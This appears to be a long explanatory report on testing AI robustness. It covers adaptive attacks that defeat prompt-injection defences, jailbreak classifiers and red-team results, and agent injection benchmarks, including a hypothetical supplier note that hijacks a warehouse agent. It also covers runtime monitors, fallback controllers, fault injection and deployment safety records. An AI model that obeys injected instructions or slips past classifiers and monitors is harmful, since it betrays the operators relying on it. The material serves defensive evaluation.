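Attacking a language model automatically is harder than attacking an image classifier, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and small changes in wording have unpredictable effects. One well-known gradient method sends the model 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a text fragment of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Many developers have therefore tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs using little computation.

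Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with more effort than the original tests, adapting their methods to each defence. They used programs that improve their attacks after each failure and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of the adapted automated attacks |
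|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
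| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

A standard collection of fixed injection attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. The number of participants affects the human result, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

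These attackers had advantages that outsiders may lack. When they attacked the filters, for example, their program could see the filter's confidence that a text was hostile. Nasr and colleagues explain that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them, and that security engineers traditionally assume that an attacker knows the design. This is the right assumption for a developer who promises robustness without qualification. If the promise covers only outsiders who get ten attempts and no feedback, the rates in the table overstate the risk. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence had its own test tasks.

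The filters still have some value because they stop careless attackers and are easy to install, but stacking several of them did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because the automated graders that decide whether an attack has worked are also models that an attack program can fool.

### Safeguard classifiers

The AI company Anthropic has developed filters on a larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one that checks users' requests and another that checks the model's reply as the model produces it and can stop it partway. The developers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and acceptable kinds of content, and use language models to generate training examples from it. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

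The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many harmful requests. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts on an early version of the system, no human tester found one that extracted answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to most of the test questions. A later version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needing 23.7% more computation. The human testing and the low refusal rate therefore describe different versions, and the one people attacked refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

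*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) changes the design in three ways. First, the classifier now reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a harmful reply can look harmless on its own. Second, a classifier that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Third, small probes read the main model's internal calculations, which takes little extra computation because the model performs them anyway. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed one fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, spent more than 1,700 hours on it.

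The cascade saves compute mostly by running the second, larger check on only a few exchanges. If the first check uses 1% as much compute as the main model, the second uses 50%, and 2% of exchanges go on to the second, the average added compute is 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 2%. However, an attack that the first check misses never reaches the second. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, in which a fast first classifier only decides whether a conversation concerns biology. A broad question like this suits the first stage because the topic is harder to disguise than the intention.

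Even small false refusal rates matter because attacks are rare. If a classifier screens a million requests a day, a false refusal rate of 0.05% blocks about 500 harmless ones. If the same million contain 10 attacks and the classifier stops them all, only 10 of its 510 refusals, or about 2%, are justified.

When a safeguard eventually fails, the hours experts needed to break it are a useful measure of its strength. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For biological misuse, however, the time its experts needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Seven hours of work will deter a curious user but not an organised group. The figure also depends on the experts' skill, and once one of them publishes the technique,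 the next attacker needs almost no time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a language model released in September of that year, describes one such test in more detail. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattacks past the classifiers. It found no universal jailbreak and no complete attack that used Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers produced a working attack, but only by combining material that Anthropic's rules permit with the work of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the danger, but confirming this requires a comparison with the weaker model working alone, which a test of a single model doesn't provide.

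Anthropic does not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust, and it has chosen a wide safety margin, accepting that they will block some harmless work as a result. It rates a jailbreak by how much an attacker gains, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. These distinctions matter in disputes over whether a safeguard has failed. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected one claimed jailbreak of an earlier model, Fable 5, because it said some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general public information. A success rate therefore depends on who decides what counts as a jailbreak, and the developer has an interest in that decision.

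### Prompt injection in agents

An agent is a model that can act, for instance by sending email or running programs. Suppose the warehouse company uses one to read delivery notes and assign vehicles to loading bays. A dishonest supplier could put an instruction in a note for the agent to send a valuable pallet to the wrong bay. The supplier needs no access to the company's computers, and the same note would work at any other warehouse with a vulnerable agent.

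The security firm Gray Swan held a public contest with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers to find out how often such attacks work. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that some attempts succeeded against every model. Gray Swan built a benchmark from the attacks in its contests that worked on many models. The version in Anthropic's system card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, all involving serious harm such as leaked data or unwanted payments.

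| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding.

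These figures depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts and Fable 5 scored 2.8%. Both rates more than doubled in the later version, probably because it added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the contests, because attackers often tailor their attacks to a particular model, and that model then typically does worse on the benchmark.

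Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures, gives a less comfortable picture. It attacked Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each:

| Model (with extended reasoning) | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
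| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes look for injected instructions in the material an agent reads. Fable 5.1 has the best results on the fixed benchmark but the worst in this table, so a buyer who compared it with Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark alone would choose the model that Shade broke more often. Greater capability does not bring greater robustness here either, since Sonnet 5 is the least capable of the three.

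Even this test may be too easy in one respect, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. A low attack success rate could mean that a model resists injection or only that it differs from the models Shade was trained against. The test is harsh in another respect, because real attackers rarely know the exact task and usually can't try 200 times without someone noticing. Gray Swan also found and corrected an error in the settings, where some runs it had reported as "without thinking" had used extended reasoning.

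### Counting attempts

If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate rises more slowly because attacks succeed almost at once in some scenarios and nearly always fail in others, so later attempts increasingly go to the hard ones. Testers therefore have to measure the risk from a hundred attempts, because they can't calculate it from the rate for one.

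The choice of unit can also make a defence look better than it is. In Shade's attacks on Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the number of scenarios that Shade could break at least once fell by only 42%, from 31 to 18. The number of scenarios is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, and the success rate per attempt is more relevant when a company blocks a sender after the first suspicious message.

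How well an agent resists prompt injection can depend heavily on the environment it works in. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A claim that an agent "resists prompt injection" is therefore too vague unless it specifies the agent's tools, the safeguards, the number of attempts and what the attacker can learn from each failure.

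A low success rate per attempt can still mean regular losses. If a supplier sends a hostile note to 1,000 warehouses and each agent has a 0.1% chance of following it, one warehouse on average will lose a pallet. The supplier would also send the note that worked best in rehearsal rather than an average one.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers can miss a weakness because their methods or budget are limited. How reassuring a failed attack is depends on how often the same attack would find a weakness that exists.

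Imagine that half of all defences of some type have a serious weakness. A weak attack finds it in 10% of the cases where it exists. If that attack fails, the probability of a serious weakness is still

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%,

which is hardly lower than before the test. If a strong attack finds 90% of such weaknesses and fails, the probability drops to 0.05/0.55 ≈ 9%. The fixed lists that Nasr and colleagues criticise resemble the weak attack, since defences that had passed them fell almost every time to something stronger.

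Testers cannot know an attack's true detection rate on a new defence, but they can estimate it by running the attack on systems with known or planted weaknesses. If the attack misses most of these, its failure on the system under test provides little assurance. The estimate will be too high if the unknown weaknesses are harder to find than the known or planted ones.

If 200 attempted attacks all fail, the usual calculation puts the success rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those 200, and a new attacker has no reason to choose them that way. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

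### Limiting what injected text can do

Training, filters and probes are meant to make an agent less likely to follow hostile text. Developers can also limit the damage if it does. Anthropic's Auto Mode, for example, scans material before an agent reads it and separately blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in its browser tests, but only with Auto Mode on. An attack has to get past two defences that check different things, which is better than two filters checking the same text. However, the action blocker is also a classifier, so an attacker can search for dangerous actions that it would classify as harmless.

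A stricter design removes this judgement from the model. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues have one model write a plan from the user's request before seeing any outside material. A second model reads the outside material but can't act. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from. If the manager asks the agent to email today's delivery list to the night supervisor, the software can require the address to come from the company's directory, so a delivery note can't redirect the email, however persuasive its wording. The system completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

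The lost tasks result partly from the guarantee. An agent sometimes has to change its plan because of something it reads, such as a note that a bay is closed, and the software can't always distinguish such a change from an attack. The guarantee also doesn't cover the accuracy of what the agent reports, so a false weight on a delivery note can still end up in the list that the supervisor receives.

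OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, which is a good reason to start with limits on what the agent can do. Testers can verify these limits by checking which actions the software permits. If the software works correctly, the results hold even for wording that nobody has thought of yet, whereas evidence that a filter stopped past attacks loses value whenever attackers improve. The warehouse agent should therefore have no connection to the vehicles' brakes, and a person should have to approve any change to a valuable pallet's destination. Filters are better suited to the remaining harms, such as a pallet at the wrong bay, where an occasional failure delays work by an hour and injures nobody.

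## Fault-injection experiments and recovery mechanisms

Limits on what an agent can do reduce the harm from one bad decision, but parts of a system will still fail. In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose, for example by unplugging the warehouse vehicle's camera or replacing its live image with an old one, and record how the system responds. They don't have to wait for rare failures and can repeat the same fault after every software change.

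### Measuring the loss

Analysts usually plot a system's performance over time. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, describe a typical curve in which performance is steady, drops after the disturbance, stays low for a while and then climbs back. Analysts use the curve to measure how deep the drop is, how long it lasts and how fast performance recovers. The area between the curve and the normal level gives the total service lost.

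Suppose a fault takes 40% of a warehouse's vehicles out of service for 10 minutes, and they then return at a steady rate over the next 20. The loss is

0.4 × 10 + ½ × 0.4 × 20 = 8 full-service minutes,

the same as if the whole fleet had stood still for 8 minutes. A fault that removes only 10% of the vehicles but lasts two hours costs 0.1 × 120 = 12. It does more damage, although a report on the worst moment would make it look four times milder.

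The figures also depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries. In the 40% example, an analyst who counts 95% of normal service as recovered records a recovery time of 17.5 minutes instead of 20. The average loss is 27% over the half hour of the event and 13% over a full hour. To take this choice away from the analyst, Strzoda and colleagues trained programs to label the stages of simulated wireless-network outages. The best programs' estimates of overall resilience were off by less than 1% on the networks, but by 1.65% to 9.56% on a simulated airport in bad weather, which they had not seen in training. For a single product, it is simpler to set the boundaries and the acceptance criterion before the test.

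Testers have to record unsafe behaviour separately from lost service, because a system can be unsafe while it keeps running. A vehicle that keeps driving after its camera freezes, for example, is still in service but could hit someone.

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) applied such measures to a learned controller for a simulated power grid. One program erased or distorted the measurements that the controller received, while the grid itself stayed intact. With a 20% chance of a new fault every five minutes, the grid ran about 95% as long before failing as it did without faults. A second program, which had learned when and what to falsify, cut this to less than 30%. Yet the controller's performance dipped less often under the learned attack (0.38 times per 1,000 steps against 0.64) and less deeply. This is probably because a blackout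 ends the run, so the worst failures leave no recovery to measure. Reports of recovery times therefore need to include the number of runs that never recovered.

Testers can also inject faults inside a network. TensorFI is a tool for this, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists it among the forerunners of today's tests on language-model agents. A common hardware fault flips one of the 32 bits that store a weight. If the weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it by only 0.00000006, but flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An average over random flips hides this difference, so testers should report results by bit position. Checking that every weight lies within its normal range would catch the exponent flip but miss the last-bit flip, which hardly matters because the change is so small.

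### Anticipate, withstand, recover, adapt

The performance curve covers only part of resilience. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Special Publication 800-160, volume 2) sets four goals. It is written for organisations that face skilled attackers and assumes that an attacker will get in and stay, but most of its techniques also apply to accidents.

| Goal | Meaning | Example for the warehouse |
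|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Stay prepared for adversity | Keep a spare camera and a tested copy of the previous software |
| Withstand | Continue essential functions despite adversity | The vehicle stops safely and others take over its deliveries |
| Recover | Restore functions during and after adversity | Replace the camera and run the start-up check |
| Adapt | Change functions or their support as conditions are expected to change | Retune the monitor before the fleet gets a new type of camera |

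NIST notes that a system can withstand a problem without detecting it. For example, the vehicle's pressure-sensitive bumper works even if no one knows the camera has failed. But recovery usually requires a diagnosis, which many AI systems cannot provide. HIVEMIND's *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define* (2026) reports on a review of eight teams of language-model agents that write software. Diagnosis was largely absent in these teams, and anticipation was only partly developed. The existing safeguards mostly checked the software the agents produced, not whether the team itself was working properly.

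A single fault injection tests how well a system withstands a fault and recovers from it. To test whether the system adapts, engineers have to repeat the same fault months later and see whether the loss is smaller.

### Runtime monitors

A fallback is useless if nothing triggers it. A runtime monitor can fail by missing an error or by raising a false alarm, and Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured both. They trained a small network to find the runway in simulated images of an aircraft's approach and gave it three monitors:

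- The flight monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range that the network was designed for.
- The image monitor checks brightness, saturation and two other properties, and rejects images whose values were rare in the training data.
- The internal monitor compares values inside the network with those that accompanied correct detections in training.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images of new runways, by a strict standard that counts a badly placed outline as an error. The last column below is derived from the others.

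| Monitor | Errors caught (share of all images) | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flight | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors halve the number of missed errors, but they reject 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut the missed errors to 12.0%. A pilot who received only the accepted results would still get a wrong one more than one time in six. Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems are not available often enough for safety-critical use.

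The image monitor did better when the images were clearly abnormal. Under the heaviest noise, the network misclassified 81.6% of images and the monitor rejected all of them, including those classified correctly. It was too cautious under the lightest noise, rejecting nearly every image even though the network was right 68% of the time. The internal monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images under the heaviest noise, compared with the 81.6% that the network misclassified. It depends on values that the network computes, and noise disrupts these too.

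False alarms would be a serious problem on the warehouse vehicle. If its camera takes 10 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image means 36 needless stops an hour, and the robustness claim allows one. The monitor could wait for three alarms in a row before braking, but this would take 0.2 seconds of the half second available for detecting a fault. It would also help little if false alarms come in runs, as they might in a long aisle where every image looks like the last. Testers can measure how often the monitor misses a real fault by freezing the image at random moments while the vehicle is moving.

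### Switching to a simple, trusted controller

When a monitor raises an alarm, another component has to take control. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001, designates that component in advance. It combines a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that determines which of them is in charge (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls it fundamental to the design that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the main one; it only has to keep the system safe.

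On the vehicle, the main controller could drive using the neural network while the safe controller does nothing but brake. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, and the brakes take over when that distance falls to

v × 0.5 + v²/(2a) + 1 metres.

Here v is the speed and a is the braking rate. The half-second reaction time and 1-metre margin are the same as in the robustness claim, so the limit is still 4 metres at top speed, but it falls to 2 metres at 1 metre per second. The rule does not depend on the network's output, so engineers can verify the scanner, the arithmetic and the brakes and leave the network out of the safety argument.

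This safeguard reduces the vehicle's performance. The scanner can't distinguish a person from a parked pallet, so the vehicle stops for both. If the floor may be wet and the engineers can guarantee only half the braking rate, the limit at full speed grows to 6 metres, and the vehicle will rarely reach full speed in a busy aisle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots. The main controller may act freely only within the region where the safe controller can provably take over. The method calculates that region during operation for the current conditions, instead of always assuming the worst case. The robot stayed safe under fault injection. The vehicle could likewise use the 6-metre limit only when a sensor reports a wet floor, but a failure of that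 sensor would then become dangerous.

A vehicle whose camera fails can stop, or it can continue at a quarter of its normal speed, guided by the scanner. If the camera repair and start-up check take 40 minutes, a stopped vehicle loses 40 minutes of service. A slowed vehicle loses the equivalent of 30 and needs less than half a metre to stop. Whether the extra 10 minutes of service justify the risk depends on what the scanner misses, such as a hand or a ladder above the height of its beam.

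### Why a second copy helps less than expected

Redundancy, which the AI Act names as one route to robustness, means having more than one component that can do the same job. If two models each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of inputs. If instead a fifth of each model's failures come from a cause that affects both models at once, these shared failures occur on 0.2% of inputs, and the remaining 0.8% coincide by chance on 0.008 × 0.008 ≈ 0.006%. The total is about 0.2%, or 20 times the figure for independent models. Adding a third model with the same shared weakness would not reduce the 0.2% of shared failures.

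*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated and design-level faults, which are common in learned components. Running two copies of a vehicle's network on two cameras protects against a cracked lens, but both copies will miss the same worker in dark clothes at 50 lux. Training a second network of a different design on the same photographs may not help much either, if few of them show people in dark clothes.

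The nuclear industry has long experience with this problem. *GURU* reports that the dominant common-cause concern in its digital control systems is software faults shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is diversity, which means using components that work in different ways. NIST lists diversity and redundancy as separate techniques. A laser scanner backs up a camera better than a second camera would, because the scanner also works in the dark.

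Developers can measure how often two person detectors fail together by running both on the same 10,000 encounters with people and counting the joint misses. If each detector misses 1%, both should miss about one person if their failures are independent, and about 21 if they share a fifth of their failures. The encounters must include the conditions most likely to defeat both detectors, or the test will overstate their independence. Developers should also count false alarms, because a vehicle that brakes when either detector reports a person can stop needlessly almost twice as often as it would with one detector, if the two have similar false-alarm rates.

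### Handing over to a person

People who work with an AI system adjust to it and may be slow to notice when it gets worse, which may limit their value as a backup even though a human operator seems like the most diverse one. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves, received AI advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials.

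In the ten trials before the change, this group's final choices were good 69.6% of the time. The rate fell to 20.8% in the next five trials and rose to 32.8% in the last five. These rates are 30% and 47% of the earlier level, so the group kept only about 38.5% of its performance over the ten trials after the change. Of the 48 people whose earlier results were good enough to compare, only four (8.3%) got back to 90% of their own baseline. The choices they made before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the decline came from following the advice. Ten trials are too few to show how long a full recovery would take.

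Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. Liu also examined data from 223 people with an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology. On cases where the AI was wrong, they were right 51.0% of the time before they saw its advice and 43.9% afterwards. Telling people to distrust the system has a drawback, because in a similar task with works of art, those who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

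No supervisor could take over the warehouse vehicle within half a second, so a person can help it recover but can't help with its emergency stop. A supervisor deciding whether the vehicle may restart should look at the aisle before seeing the vehicle's own assessment. The supervisor is also a weaker backup if the restart is recommended by an AI assistant that runs on the same model as the vehicle, because the assistant and the vehicle can then be wrong for the same reason.

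### Rollback and interrupted actions

If the vehicle starts missing people after an update, its operators can roll back to the previous version. This works when the update caused the fault, but if the cause is a new set of lamps, the previous version will probably miss people too. Rolling back can also bring back a weakness that the update had fixed. After data poisoning, the operators need a version from before the tampering, which may be several updates old. NIST describes the central difficulty of recovery as knowing how far to trust restored functions and data, and warns that an attacker may use the confusion to get back in. An old version should therefore pass the same start-up check as a new one, on the hardware now installed.

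Rollback restores software but doesn't undo actions the software has already taken. Suppose the agent that assigns vehicles to loading bays orders a pallet moved, then crashes before the confirmation arrives. A second pallet may go out if the agent repeats the order, but the first may never leave if it assumes the order succeeded.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten kinds of fault into a program that carries out actions for a language-model agent. In 117 of 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, simpler versions of the program performed the action more than once, while the full version never did. The full version gives each action a fixed identifier, so that the receiving system ignores repeats, and keeps a lasting record of what it has started and finished. After a crash, it also checks the receiving system to find out whether the action went through. When Xu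 switched off only this check, no action ran twice, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 cases where the crash came just after an action.

With these safeguards, the full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also kept each action open until a record was written, so when Xu injected faults into record writing, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. A company would probably accept these drawbacks for payments or valuable pallets but not for routine status messages.

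### Chaos tests on teams of agents

Netflix engineers regularly disrupted their own live service to see whether it would keep working, a practice that became known as chaos engineering. Researchers now do the same to teams of language-model agents, usually in test environments. *MA-Mesh* (2026) shuts agents down without warning, alters their instructions, corrupts the messages between them, or does all three at once.

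The largest of these experiments, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. This rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the receiving agent worked with what was left.

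In other tests too, partial failures caused more trouble than complete ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) uses a program placed between an agent and its tools to change what the tools return. When a tool failed outright, five agents passed between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 trials on average, depending on the fault. When the tool returned poor data, they passed only 4.2 to 5.2. *agentchaos sdk* (2026), which describes the AgentChaos toolkit of 65 kinds of fault, reports that cut-off replies were among the most harmful faults and that attempts to diagnose them were right only 4.3% of the time. A simple remedy is to have each message list its required fields, so that ordinary software can detect and reject incomplete messages that might otherwise go unnoticed.

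How the agents are organised matters too, but two studies disagree about which structure is best. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each team produce errors, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

| Structure | Performance lost with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Tasks completed despite message faults (Zhou and colleagues) |
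|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Flat: agents communicate as equals | 10.5% | 53.0% |

The hierarchy came first in one study and last in the other, probably because the label matters less than the number of separate routes by which information reaches the final decision-maker. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the top agent saw several agents' answers to the same problem and could reject a bad one. In the later study, nearly all of the flat team's advantage came from faults in the last step, where evidence goes to a checker or decision-maker. When that message was lost, the flat teams' completion rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others' because the evidence could arrive another way. When the fault came earlier, the difference was under one point.

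Zhou and colleagues compared ways to rescue failed runs and found that switching the agents to a flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of them, while switching to a different language model rescued at most 4.5%. A company whose agents keep failing in this way should look at how they are connected before paying for a better model. Recovery failed whenever one fault reached all the available routes, so adding routes has the same limit as adding detectors.

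### Unforeseen faults and harmful fallbacks

A fault-injection test shows nothing unless the fault takes effect. If an agent finishes before the damaged message reaches it, the run looks like a success. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked each injection and excluded those that never arrived, and *MA-Mesh* requires at least one affected agent in every run. A supplier who reports that a system survived 1,000 injected faults should say how many of them reached the system.

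Supporting a 99.9% rate of safe stops takes about 3,000 camera faults without a failure, as with the encounters in the robustness claim. But if all 3,000 are frozen images on a dry, level floor, they provide almost no evidence about a camera that freezes on a wet ramp. Varying the speed, load, floor and fault timing is more informative than repeating the easiest case.

Even a varied list contains only faults that somebody thought of. Zhou and colleagues drew theirs from 31 standards and earlier studies, which makes major omissions less likely, but a new kind of agent can fail in ways that no standard describes. Simplex offers some protection because its switch depends on the state of the system, not on the cause of the fault. The laser scanner triggers the brakes at 4 metres whether the network failed because of dust, a software bug or something nobody has seen before. But Simplex does not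 protect against an unforeseen fault that affects the scanner or the brakes.

A fallback can also do harm when it works as designed. Hard braking may throw a pallet off the vehicle, and a vehicle that stops to protect one person can endanger others if it blocks a fire exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime checks focus on local safety, such as avoiding a collision, and don't consider whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. The danger grows when many systems fall back at once, as when driverless taxis halted in the streets during a blackout in San Francisco. If a lost network signal makes all 50 vehicles in a warehouse stop, they may block every aisle, even though each passed its own test.

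Testers therefore need to trigger the fallback in the whole fleet as well as in one vehicle, and at awkward places and times. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, Amazon Web Services' guidance for companies that run AI agents, recommends fault-injection experiments at least once a month. It also recommends written criteria for when the fallback should start, how much loss is acceptable and how long recovery may take. The warehouse's criteria should also list the places where a vehicle must never stop.

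## Records and incident reports from deployed systems

A system in daily use encounters faults that no tester thought of, so its operating record can reveal weaknesses that earlier tests missed. But operators can't repeat a real event under controlled conditions, and they often change the system while its record is still growing.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the warehouse vehicle passes n people and hits nobody. If it has the same independent probability p of hitting someone each time, the probability of such a clean record is

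(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a vehicle has a probability p of colliding with each person it encounters, and encounters are independent, its chance of passing n people without a collision is about e^(−pn). This equals 5% when pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. A vehicle with a collision rate above 3/n would therefore pass n people without a collision less than 5% of the time, so after such a record its owner can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 encounters without a collision, the upper limit is 3 in 1,000, which at 200 encounters a day still allows a collision about every other day.

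Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company needs

3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the limit is then 4.74/n.

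Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that the robotaxi company Waymo, then selling about 50,000 rides a week, would need perhaps 20 years at that pace without a death to show that it was no worse than an average human driver. The fleet has since grown much larger, and Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. Waymo still considers this too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths in the areas where it drives, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

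Miles driven with an old software version are evidence about a new one only if the update made nothing worse. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks, each version covers 20 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the rule of three shows only that the death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, an upper limit about 14 times the human rate. Waymo pools all its versions and points out that studies of automatic emergency braking pool systems from several manufacturers. Pooling gives a good estimate of the fleet's average safety to date, but a weaker one of the current version's safety, because the latest update may have introduced a fault.

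### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
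| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The first row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, where the human rate predicts about 58. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of at most about 9, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

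Making the crash data for Waymo and human drivers comparable is harder. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, requires from operators of driverless cars, which include very minor contacts. The human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes, and from official estimates of miles driven. Waymo restricts the human figures to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Matching locations matters a great deal because the resulting human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

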